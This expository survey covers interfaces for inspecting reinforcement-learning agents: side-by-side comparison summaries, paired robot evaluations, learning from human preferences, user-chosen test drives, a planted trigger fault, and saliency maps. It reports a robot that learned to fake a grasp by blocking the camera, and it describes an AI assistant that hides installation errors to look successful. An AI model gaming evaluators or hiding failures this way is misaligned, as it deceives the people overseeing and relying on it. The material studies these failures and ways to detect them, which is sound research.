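A comparison view shows two agents, or two possible actions, in the same situation, either as a pair of videos or as two figures moving through one scene. Without it, people watching a single agent have to imagine what a different one would have done. Someone choosing between two versions of a warehouse robot can use the view to see how they differ, and someone examining one robot can compare what it did with something else it could have done.

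A comparison view lets people check whether a run would have looked different if the agent had learned something else. They can check this only for the alternative on the screen, and only if the display includes whatever makes the two runs different.

### Finding the moments where two agents part ways

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two good agents. HIGHLIGHTS, the program from the last section that picks high-stakes moments, may pick the same kinds of moment for both agents, and both may handle them well, so the viewer may see little difference. If it picks different moments, the viewer never sees how either agent would have handled the moments picked for the other.

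In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir proposed a joint summary made of disagreements, the moments when two agents would take different actions. Their program, called DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

1. It runs one agent, the leader, in a simulator, and at every step looks up what the other agent would do.
2. When the two actions differ, it lets the second agent go its own way for a few steps (five in the arcade game Frogger, ten in a driving simulation) and records the result.
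3. It puts the second agent back where the disagreement began, and follows the leader to the next one.
4. After ten games it swaps the roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. It ranks the disagreements and keeps five that overlap little.

Many disagreements come to nothing. One car overtakes on the left and another on the right, and a moment later both are in the same lane. The program therefore ranks a disagreement by where the agents end up. It rescales each agent's estimates of future reward to run from 0 to 1, and takes the value V(s) of a state to be the sum of the two agents' estimates for it. The importance of a disagreement is

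|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|,

where s_L and s_D are the last states that the leader and the other agent reach.

One CoinRun agent might go for the coin while another just runs right. If both are good at clearing pits and dodging enemies, their separate summaries could be almost identical. In a level where the path forks below a ledge with the coin on it, the coin-seeker would jump up and the right-runner would carry on underneath. The figures below are invented.

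| Where an agent ends up | Coin-seeker's estimate | Right-runner's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ledge, beside the coin | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Further right, past the coin | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A viewer who sees both continuations can immediately tell that the agents have different goals. But the importance is only 0.3, because each agent rates its own destination higher and the two preferences partly cancel out. If the right-runner's preference were as strong as the coin-seeker's, the importance would be zero. A disagreement that leaves one agent safe and the other next to an enemy would score much higher, since both agents would rate the second position as bad. The formula is therefore better at finding differences in competence than in goals, and a five-clip summary might leave out the fork.

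The program also depends on the situations it is given. In ordinary CoinRun levels, these two agents would have no reason to part ways.

### What people learned about two agents

Amitai and Amir first tested whether people could pick the better of two Frogger agents. Their three agents scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Some of the 74 participants watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the others watched joint summaries that showed both agents on the screen.

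People who saw separate summaries struggled to pick the better agent, even when it scored twice as high as the other. Some of them thought the best of the three agents was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip of the frog hopping between logs. People who saw joint summaries chose correctly much more often in the two comparisons involving the best agent (p < 0.001 for both). They also did better than the separate-summary group when the two agents had similar scores (p = 0.018).

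A second study, with 45 people, was about the agents' goals. One simulated car had learned from rewards for driving fast with a clear road ahead, another from rewards for keeping away from all nearby cars, and a third from rewards for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Participants said which of two cars showed more of a given trait.

Here the results were mixed. Joint summaries did significantly better for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. For the other pair, people did somewhat worse with joint summaries on one of the two questions, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.187). In those clips, the car that valued a clear road had no traffic in its lane, so it drove faster than the other car, and viewers wrongly took its speed as a sign that it was less concerned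 about keeping its distance.

Neither study found a significant difference in people's confidence or satisfaction. In the second study, where everyone used both kinds of summary, most people thought the two kinds were equally useful.

The Frogger result is strong, but the joint summaries differed from the other group's both in the moments they picked and in showing the two agents together. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) come closer to separating the effects of these differences in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*. They showed robots in pairs throughout and varied only how the software chose the situations.

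Du and colleagues' robots had to cross a crowd of ten simulated people without touching anyone. Each robot can choose from a continuous range of speeds and directions, so two robots almost never do exactly the same thing, and nearly every moment would count as a disagreement. The researchers' program instead controls the crowd and searches for crowd movements that make the two robots diverge. It scores each run by how much the robots' actions differ at each step and how far apart they finish. The score includes the final distance because two robots that keep swerving in opposite directions can still stay close together.

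Forty people judged three robots taken from different stages of the same training. With situations found by the search, they picked the better of two robots 95% of the time, compared with 54% for randomly chosen situations, which is barely better than guessing. When they had to rank all three, 65% got the order right with the search's situations and 30% with random ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

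Random situations were least useful for comparing good robots. With clips of random situations, 80% of people agreed that the robots they ranked worst and middle were easy to tell apart, but only 35% agreed about the middle and best. With clips found by search, about 80% also found the middle and best easy to tell apart. As agents improve, ordinary runs show the differences between them less often.

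Du and colleagues' figures come from only six clips for each method. A clip chosen to show the greatest difference is also not typical, so a robot that is usually better could look worse in it. The three robots had learned from the same reward, so the study shows that searching for contrasts helps people judge competence, but not whether it helps them identify goals.

### What one agent could have done instead

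People who want to examine an agent often have no second agent to compare it with. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, adapted the disagreement method to a single agent. Their contrastive highlights show the agent's chosen action beside its second choice. At each step, the program makes the agent take its second choice once, lets it follow its normal policy for a few steps, records where it goes, and then returns it to the original moment. Viewers see the clips where the two paths end in states that the agent values most differently.

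Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) describe the method more fully in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, where they rename it COViz. They tested it with three simulated cars that received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. People watched four clips of each car, then said which of two rewards it prioritised. Septon and colleagues describe "indifferent" as a third possible answer, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

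Two studies compared contrastive highlights, reward decomposition, and the two combined. Reward decomposition is a bar chart that splits the agent's estimate of future reward by type of reward. In the first study, which analysed 115 people, each person saw only one of these three explanations, and another group saw ordinary clips. In the second, 49 people tried all three. The table gives the share of correct answers.

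| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | not tested |
| Contrastive highlights | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. In the second study the combination always came last, so practice may have helped, but practice cannot explain the result of the first study.

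Viewers who saw only contrastive highlights did little better than chance. The highlights show what would have happened on the other path, but viewers must work out for themselves why the agent preferred one path to the other. A car that moves to the right has both changed lanes and reached the right-hand lane, so a reward for either could explain the move. The combination helped most with a car whose two strongest preferences could both explain the same move.

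People were poor judges of which explanation worked. In the first study, those who saw both explanations got about 50% more answers right than those who saw only contrastive highlights, but the two groups were almost equally confident (4.03 and 4.04 out of 5). In the second study, 57% of people ranked contrastive highlights first and 53% ranked the combination last, some because they found it confusing.

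The method is also limited technically because it forces only one action, which an agent can often undo at the next step. When Amitai and colleagues chose moments as HIGHLIGHTS does, by the gap between the agent's estimates for different actions, the cars quickly returned to their original course and the two paths looked almost the same. The researchers suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions or letting users choose the alternative.

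Both paths also come from the same policy. After the forced action, the agent goes back to pursuing whatever goal it learned, so the viewer doesn't see how an agent with the intended goal would behave. Still, if the forced action carried the CoinRun agent up to the ledge and it then ran straight past the coin, few viewers would still believe it was trying to get coins. But the program might not pick that clip, because it chooses clips using the agent's own estimates, as HIGHLIGHTS does.

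### Paired videos of robots in 2025 and 2026

Robot researchers have since used side-by-side comparison on a much larger scale, mostly to find out which policy is best. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies for a robot arm. For each comparison, evaluators chose their own scene and task, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why.

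To turn such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy i a score θ_i, and assumes that people prefer policy i to policy j with probability

θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

A policy with a score of 3 should therefore beat a policy with a score of 1 in three-quarters of their comparisons. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty. They also ranked the policies with an exhaustive test of 4,284 runs. The ranking from their 612 comparisons was closer to the exhaustive ranking than one from a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks was. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

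The evaluators regularly gave two runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot moved faster or more confidently. That may be a good reason to prefer a robot, but a similar judgement counted against the best Frogger agent, whose hops looked indecisive. A preference combines what the robot achieved with how it looked while doing it, so Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences.

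These evaluators worked in robotics laboratories, but *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from ordinary people online. They watched pairs of videos of simulated robots attempting the same task from the same starting conditions. To take part, people had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. They also had to describe what each robot did before choosing between them, and the researchers found that asking for written reasons made their answers more accurate. Designers of inspection tools could ask for written reasons too, with little effort.

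A policy that succeeds by accident can win even a fair comparison. Jangir and colleagues describe one that slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench and succeeded because the object happened to be in the way. An automated judge scored it above policies that moved around more and failed. Showing the videos side by side does not reveal the coincidence, because the object is in the same place in both; someone would have to move the object and test the policies again.

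People comparing two clips may also be asked to judge things that a clip cannot show. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) describes a blind test of two ways of producing robot demonstrations, one based on videos of human hands and the other on a person steering the robot. Participants saw only successful runs, and preferred the hand-based ones in 70% of comparisons. They were asked to consider, among other things, whether the movement was safe and repeatable. But a clip of one success is little evidence of whether the robot would succeed again, and participants did not see the failed runs, which would have been the best evidence.

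*R2S-Eval* (2026) replaces the human viewer with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. The model compares descriptions of two anonymous videos and must pick a winner. This saves a great deal of work, but the designers intend the model to match human preferences, and if it succeeds, it will also repeat the mistakes that all human viewers make.

### When both videos hide the same thing

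A well-known case shows how a whole group of viewers can make the same mistake. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them a score to maximise. People with no special expertise watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a person might compare several hundred to several thousand pairs for one task.

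The software used the answers to learn a reward, r̂, that would explain people's choices. It applied the Bradley–Terry model to clips, so the probability that someone prefers clip 1 is

exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)].

Each agent then trained to maximise the estimated reward r̂ while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour. The two clips usually began in different situations, so they were not strictly comparison views, but the agents still learned most of the tasks.

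OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same research, describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Viewers could not tell the difference because the flat picture gave few clues to depth.

Their choices were reasonable, since a clip that seems to show a grasp is better than one that shows a miss. But real and fake grasps looked the same from that camera angle, so more comparisons would not have helped. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but the camera angle biased everyone's answers in the same direction, and the agent was trained on those answers.

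The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked. Either fix requires someone to realise that the picture hides depth, and people who have seen only the picture may not realise this.

Later interfaces are more flexible. In *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), users can drag recorded runs into order of preference, rate them or correct them, though they still can't see anything the recordings left out. Researchers can use the interface to study how the quality of feedback depends on the task and on what users know.

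Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out in general what happens when people judge runs that they see only in part. Let G be the true value of a run. A person sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the run by the value she expects on that belief, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. The probability that she prefers run 1 to run 2 is

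1 / (1 + exp(−β [G_obs(run 1) − G_obs(run 2)])),

where β measures how reliably she picks the run that looks better to her.

One example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything is wrong. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid one, she values what she sees at 0.2 × −6 = −1.2. With β = 1, she will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 98% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer the visible failure 73% of the time.

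If she is more suspicious and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, she values a clean screen at −5.4 and prefers the visible error. That solves one problem, but she now also gives −5.4 to an assistant that actually left the computer alone. That assistant would then benefit from spending effort to prove this, for instance by filling the screen with detailed logs.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two problems cover every case in which training goes wrong in this way, provided the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best to people is not the best, then compared with the best policy it must make people overestimate its results more (deceptive inflation), get worse results in order to make a good impression (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that people weigh what they see consistently, and real viewers are likely to be less consistent.

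Lang and colleagues found that a better analysis of people's answers can sometimes make up for a poor view of the agent. If the software knows what people could see and what they would conclude from it, their choices may contain enough information to recover the true values, and this correction improved the results in small experiments. In other cases, several different sets of values fit every possible answer equally well, so further comparisons over the same view cannot distinguish between them.

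## Test drives in which the user chooses the situation

A test drive is a trial run in which the user chooses the situation. She puts the agent where she wants, or changes something around it, and watches what it does.

In a test drive, the user can try a revealing situation without waiting for it to turn up in a set of clips, but she has to think of it first.

### Searching, placing and rebuilding

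These tools differ in how much the user can choose. Some search recordings for clips of the agent in a situation the user describes. This is not strictly a test drive, because the agent does nothing new, but it takes few resources and nobody can get hurt. Other tools let users set the starting point and then run the agent live. A few also let them change the environment.

The CoinRun agent runs right whether or not the coin is there, but only a user who can move the coin will see the agent run past it. In the training levels the coin is at the far right, so a search through the training runs for a level with the coin in the middle would find nothing. Choosing where the agent starts wouldn't help either, because running right would still take it towards the coin.

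In 2021 the Flowers team, a research group at the French institute Inria, released the *Interactive Deep Reinforcement Learning Demo*, which lets users test trained agents on a two-dimensional landscape in a web browser. The user draws the ground and ceiling with a mouse or generates them with sliders, adds objects, chooses the agent's body and watches the agent try to cross. The designers wanted to show how hard it is for agents to handle unfamiliar situations. They report no study of what users learned from the demo.

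Letting users choose the situation makes failures harder to interpret. A user can easily draw a wall that no agent with that body could climb, in which case the agent's failure is not evidence of a flaw in its training. She could check for this by running a second agent over the same ground. She would also need to consider whether the agent will ever meet such a wall in use.

### Turning a question into a search

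*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) introduced a tool for searching recordings, and a longer paper of the same name (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) described it more fully. Their main example is a simulated car on a four-lane highway, with lane 1 at the top of the screen and lane 4 at the bottom.

In pilot studies, people who could write requests in their own words often wrote ones too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" for a Frogger agent. The researchers therefore switched to drop-down menus. The user describes how the clip starts and ends, and can add a condition on what happens in between. The software turns these choices into a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time.

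Suppose she wants to see how the car gets from the top lane to the bottom lane when it starts out behind another car. She picks "lane 1" and "behind" for the start and "lane 4" for the end, and adds the condition that "behind" changes along the way. The formula is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4.

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point from now on" and G means "at every point from now on". The formula has three parts:

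- lane-1 ∧ behind: in the first frame, the car is in lane 1 and behind another car.
- F ¬behind: in at least one frame, the car is not behind another car.
- F G lane-4: from some frame onwards, the car stays in lane 4 until the clip ends. Because every clip has a last frame, this simply means that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame.

The following clip, cut down to four frames, would match.

| Frame | Lane | Behind another car? |
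|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |

If the car were behind another one in all four frames, the clip would fail the second part. The user could find clips like that by asking for "behind" to stay constant.

Each term in the formula is a yes-or-no check that an expert programmed in advance. "Behind", for instance, compares the car's position with those of other cars in its lane. The software reads each recording forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then backwards to find where that clip starts. It reads each recording at most twice. In a test with ten queries, the search took about a fifth of a second on average.

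A query selects clips that match a description rather than telling the car what to do. One user asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1, to see whether the car could reach lane 1 or would crash. The experimenter had to explain that the tool would show only runs in which the car succeeded. Specifying the ending filters out the failures, so a user who wants to know what usually happens can specify only the start.

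### Whether laypeople can use the menus

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people with no training in logic could use the tool. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training and some time to explore, participants answered six questions with four options each. They had to match a clip to the query that would find it, a description to a query, or a query to a description.

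Participants did better than guessing on every question, and on four of the six, about 90% answered correctly. Roughly 90% of the mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Participants rated the tool as fairly effective but not especially efficient, and several found the instructions harder than the tool itself.

The study shows that laypeople can learn to write and read such queries, but it did not test whether they can use them to find out what an agent has learned. Participants said they would have liked to see, for example, how the car reacts to obstacles, emergency vehicles and sudden braking. The menus covered none of these, because the 30,000 different queries they allowed were all about lanes and the positions of nearby cars.

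### Hunting for the trigger

To test whether the tool helps people find a fault, the researchers recruited 13 graduate students who had each taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. They thought online participants would have little reason to explore, since they would want to finish and move on. The results may therefore not apply to laypeople.

The researchers planted the fault by joining two policies. The car drove normally until a trigger event, when the second policy took over. Eight students investigated with ASQ-IT. The other five had 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the program that picks high-stakes moments, and could only step forwards and back through them.

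In a warm-up task, the car began to favour the top lane after a trigger event, and students had to pick that event from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users chose correctly, most of them as soon as they searched for the right option. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for each option to appear, and most chose the one they had seen most often.

The main task had no list. The car tried to hit other cars once it had been in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Students watched two clips of this, heard what the fault was and suggested triggers. They then used their tool to check their ideas and gave a final answer. An exact answer scored 3 points, a partly right one 1 and a wrong one 0. Students who listed the exact trigger among several possibilities at the first stage scored 2.

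| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two clips | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after investigating | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The ASQ-IT users improved, but the HIGHLIGHTS users got worse even though they watched more clips. Three HIGHLIGHTS users suggested the right trigger, then abandoned it for a broader answer that was only partly right. To keep the right answer, they needed to see the car drive normally while above another car in some other lane, but they had no way to request such a clip. One of the three, who watched 108 clips, complained, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

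An ASQ-IT user, by contrast, could vary one thing at a time. The student who had asked about lanes 3 and 1 searched for the car in lane 2 above another car, then above another car in any lane, then in lane 2 regardless of other cars, and settled on the combination of lane and position. Another student first thought, wrongly, that the car was trying to catch up with faster ones, and found the right trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

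These differences come from very few people. If the two tools were equally good, a split of exact answers at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would still occur about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS users also started ahead. The study is better evidence of how people investigate with a search tool than of how much the tool helps.

Most ASQ-IT users also adjusted their confidence sensibly, mainly by becoming less sure when their clips didn't fit their idea. One user became more confident in an answer that was only half right, which the researchers attributed to confirmation bias.

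The researchers built the trigger from two items on the menus, so every student chose from a list that contained the answer. Users of a real agent may not have this advantage. If the car had instead gone wrong above a certain speed, the students could not have queried for it. Menus can prompt users to consider causes they would otherwise have missed, but only if the expert who wrote the menus thought to include them.

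### Test-driving an agent that users taught themselves

In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), people who mostly had no background in AI taught a simulated racing car to drive. They tested it in live drives as often as they liked and decided when it was good enough.

A user of the full system teaches the car in two ways. She drives it herself with a gamepad, and she types instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A large language model turns the instructions into a short program with adjustable numbers in it. The software then adjusts the numbers, Θ, to bring the program's driving as close as possible to hers:

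Θ̂ = arg min_Θ Σ ‖a − π_Θ(s)‖.

Here a is what she did in state s, π_Θ(s) is what the program would do there, and the sum covers all her recorded driving. A very simple program might hold the car at a target speed. It gets the idea of a target from the instruction and the number, say 60, from her driving. If the car is doing 40, the gap is 20, and the program sets the accelerator at 0.2.

The system shows the user a summary of the program in plain English. She can then place the car anywhere on the track, at any angle and speed, and watch it drive. If she doesn't like what she sees, she can add or remove instructions and demonstrations, and the system retrains the car.

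A test drive can reveal mistakes that a summary hides. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a thesis that includes the same study, describes one from the pilot tests. The language model had written a program in which the steering depended partly on how fast the car was already turning. This was meant to damp the car's wobble, which required giving the turning speed a negative weight. But drivers going round a bend steer in the direction the car is already turning, so the software learned a positive weight and the car wobbled more. A summary saying that the steering took the car's rotation into account would have sounded sensible with either weight.

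### What the racing users expected

Of the 34 participants in the analysis, 29 reported little or no experience developing AI. Half used the full system, and the other half could only give demonstrations, from which an ordinary neural network learned to drive. Everyone first practised with the gamepad on random tracks, then taught and tested the car on a single track. They had to test the car at least four times before stopping, and could earn up to $5 extra depending on how fast it drove on that track from a starting point they didn't know.

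Zhu and colleagues then ran each finished agent on the familiar track from an ordinary start, from 46 awkward starts, and with random disturbances to its controls. They also ran it on ten unseen tracks, from 47 starts on each. The users rated how well they expected the agent to drive on the familiar track and on unseen ones. The table shows how much faster the agents taught with instructions were than the others, and how much higher their users rated them.

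| Where the agent drove | Lead in average speed | Lead in expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar track, ordinary start | 1.9 (p = 0.64) | 1.1 for the familiar track as a whole (p = 0.039) |
| Familiar track, awkward starts | 8.5 (p = 0.040) | Not asked separately |
| Familiar track, disturbed controls | 11.0 (p = 0.042) | Not asked separately |
| Unseen tracks | 8.1 (p = 0.034) | 0.6 (p = 0.34) |

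For scale, the average speeds from an ordinary start were 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without.

On the familiar track, users of the full system expected more of their agents, with an average rating of 5.4 against 4.3. Their higher expectations may have been justified, since they could try awkward starts themselves and their agents handled these better. Their agents were also clearly faster on unseen tracks, but the ratings there, 4.5 and 3.9, did not differ reliably. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users recognized the better performance but could not tell what would make it carry over to new tracks.

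That conclusion is too strong, because a null result from 17 people per group is weak evidence that there is no difference. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 2.0 for the difference in ratings, so the true difference could be zero or nearly twice the difference found for the familiar track. A study of this size would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about 70% of the time.

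Users also had little evidence for judging their agents. They could choose any start but only on one track, so they never saw their agent on another, and nobody paid them to think about it. Each person taught only one kind of agent and had nothing to compare it with. The study reports group averages, so we can't tell whether the people with the highest expectations had the agents that drove best. We also can't tell whether users were too hopeful overall, because ratings and speeds are on different scales.

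The point at which people stopped teaching may be more informative. The two groups' agents were about equally fast from an ordinary start, and a statistical test for similarity put the difference within 9 points (p = 0.044). From other starts, the agents taught only by demonstration were 8 to 11 points slower. Their users may have judged them mainly on ordinary runs, or may have seen the weaknesses and been unable to fix them. Knowing which starts people chose would help to decide between these explanations, but the study does not report this.

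Agents taught with the full system got faster by about 1.2 points per version (p = 0.003). Zhu and colleagues credit the feedback users got between versions. But later versions also learned from more demonstrations and instructions, and the study had no comparison group that taught without test drives.

### How many test drives are enough

Suppose an agent has a fault that appears in 5% of the situations it will meet. If the user picks situations at random, each test drive has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The chance that 20 in a row all miss it is

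0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a fault appears in 5% of test drives, more than a third of users who ran 20 drives would not see it. A user would need 59 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Users who ran only the four tests that Zhu and colleagues required would miss it 81% of the time.

| Share of situations with the fault | Chance that 20 test drives miss it | Test drives needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
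|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A user who sees no fault in 20 random test drives can be 95% confident only that the fault appears in fewer than about 14% of situations.

These are best-case figures because they hold only if the user notices the fault every time it happens. If she notices it half the time, the chance of missing a 5% fault in 20 drives rises to 60%, and she needs 119 drives instead of 59. The figures also depend on the agent behaving the same way in a test as in use, which language-model agents do not always do.

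The most important assumption is that the user picks situations at random, because the reason for letting her choose is that she might do better than chance. If she has a good idea of where the fault occurs, and one in four of her test drives shows it, she needs only 11 for a 95% chance of seeing it. But if she never tries the kind of situation where it occurs, she won't see it however many test drives she does.

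### Whether people choose better than chance

Psychologists were studying how people choose tests long before there were AI agents to inspect. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident.

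The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right at the first attempt, while 22 announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos. A student with this idea would try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear that both fitted. The students who went wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing a rule, nearly all of which fitted the rule they had in mind. Those who got it right first time had tried eight, including many that did not fit rules they had been considering.

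Someone who tests the CoinRun agent on one ordinary level after another is in a similar position. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) pointed out that Wason's students were following a positive test strategy, testing cases where they expected the answer to be yes. This is different from protecting a favourite belief, and it can expose a mistake or hide one, depending on how the person's idea relates to the truth. People therefore need not always try to prove themselves wrong by testing cases where they expect nothing to happen.

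The highway car, which tried to crash once it had been in lane 2 above another car, makes the point concrete.

| The user's idea of the trigger | What is wrong with it | A test that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Above another car, in any lane | Too broad | Above a car in lane 3, where she expects a crash and sees normal driving |
| In lane 2, above another car and going fast | Too narrow | In lane 2, above a car and going slowly, where she expects normal driving and sees the fault |

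The first user will discover her mistake if she keeps testing cases where she expects the fault and varies the lane. The second user will not discover the mistake this way, and neither did the student who tried only numbers that went up in twos. The belief that the CoinRun agent gets the coin wherever it lies is also too broad. A user can disprove it by trying levels with the coin in different places, even if she expects the agent to succeed in all of them.

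Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests, which here means trying situations where the user expects the fault, are often a sensible default. For example, suppose a rare fault appears in 5% of situations, and the user's idea of the trigger also covers 5% but is right about only half of them. Trying a situation where she expects the fault gives her a 50% chance of finding out that she is wrong, compared with under 3% if she picks at random from the situations where she expects no fault.

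Klayman and Ha also describe a small change that helped people with Wason's problem. Tweney and colleagues (1980) labelled every set of numbers either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying whether it fit the rule. People then looked for two rules and tested each with cases they expected to fit, which led them to the right answer far more often. An inspection tool could similarly ask users to describe both when the agent works properly and when it goes wrong, and then to test each description separately.

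People may also choose better tests when they don't have to think of the possible explanations themselves. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students who only had to assess hypotheses consistently tried to disprove them, but students used a different strategy when they also had to generate the hypotheses. The trigger study fits this pattern, since all eight ASQ-IT users found the trigger when they had four options to check and only four did when they had to think of it themselves. The two tasks involved different faults, however, so having options may not fully explain the difference.

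### Software that suggests what to test

The clearest evidence that users would benefit from help with testing comes from research on a program that sorts text. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) evaluated WYSIWYT/ML, a system that helps users test such programs, named after "what you see is what you test". The program in the study sorted messages from online discussion groups into four topics and got about 85% of them right. The 48 participants, none of them computer science students, had ten minutes to find its mistakes in a set of 200 messages, about 30 of which were under the wrong topic.

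Each person did this four times with different messages. One time, they chose what to check. The other three times, the system marked the messages most worth checking, using a different rule each time.

| How the system chose what to suggest | Average number of mistakes found |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 6.5 |
| Messages the program was least sure about | 12.2 |
| Messages least like those it had learned from | 10.3 |
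| Messages with few useful words | 10.0 |

People judged about 55 messages per session. A random 55 out of 200 would contain about eight mistakes, so people seem to have done no better than chance when they chose the messages themselves. This comparison is rough because they may have overlooked mistakes in messages they read, or read messages without marking them. When they were given suggestions, they clearly beat chance, but even with the best rule for suggesting messages they found fewer than half of the mistakes.

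The best rule suggested messages the program had classified with low confidence, so it gave low priority to mistakes made with high confidence. For example, the program confidently filed a message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, a religious group, under computers. Only 9 of 24 people found this mistake using that rule. When the system instead suggested messages with few useful words, 19 of 23 found it. Kulesza and colleagues propose combining the rules.

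When the user marked an answer as right or wrong, the system also gave the same mark to similar messages with the same predicted topic, and a bar showed what share of the messages had a mark. This let 55 judgements cover 117 messages. The automatic "right" marks were correct 92% of the time, and Kulesza and colleagues say that users could safely skip those messages. But the program was right about 85% of the time to begin with, so the messages marked "right" still had about half the usual error rate, and about four mistakes per session would have passed as checked. The automatic "wrong" marks were correct only 19% of the time.

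Sorting a message takes one step, while an agent's run may take thousands, so these figures may not carry over to agents, but the methods could. A tool for the racing car could show which combinations of position, angle and speed the user has tried and suggest one she hasn't. Zhu lists suggesting informative starting points as future work. If an agent had learned the wrong goal, the rule for choosing suggestions would matter a great deal. The CoinRun agent may be confident in its actions as it runs past the coin, in which case a tool that suggested situations where the agent was uncertain would never suggest moving the coin. A tool that suggested unfamiliar situations would be more likely to do so, but only if it treated the coin's position as important, since a level with a moved coin looks almost the same as any other.

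## Explanations added to the replay

In a replay or a test drive, users see what an agent does but have to work out why, so researchers have tried adding explanations. Some highlight the parts of the image that affect the agent's action, and some break down the reward the agent expects by type. Others show how the situation would have to change for the agent to act differently, and still others let the user ask why it took one action instead of another.

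An explanation may suggest a reason that the user had not considered, but it may also make her more confident in a wrong one.

### Maps of what affects the action

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a frame of the game, brightest where the picture has most effect on the agent's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring the picture one patch at a time:

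1. Feed the original frame to the agent's network and note the score it gives each action.
2. Blur a small patch, feed in the altered frame and note the new scores.
3. Record how much the scores changed as the saliency of that patch.
4. Repeat at every fifth pixel across the frame, and colour the result.

The saliency of the patch around point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²,

where I is the frame, I′ is the same frame with that patch blurred, and π_u is the list of scores. Suppose the scores for three actions are 2, 1 and 0.5. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0.5, the ball's saliency is ½(1 + 1) = 1. If blurring some background changes only the second score, to 1.1, the saliency there is 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a grey square would add edges to the picture, and the network might react to those.

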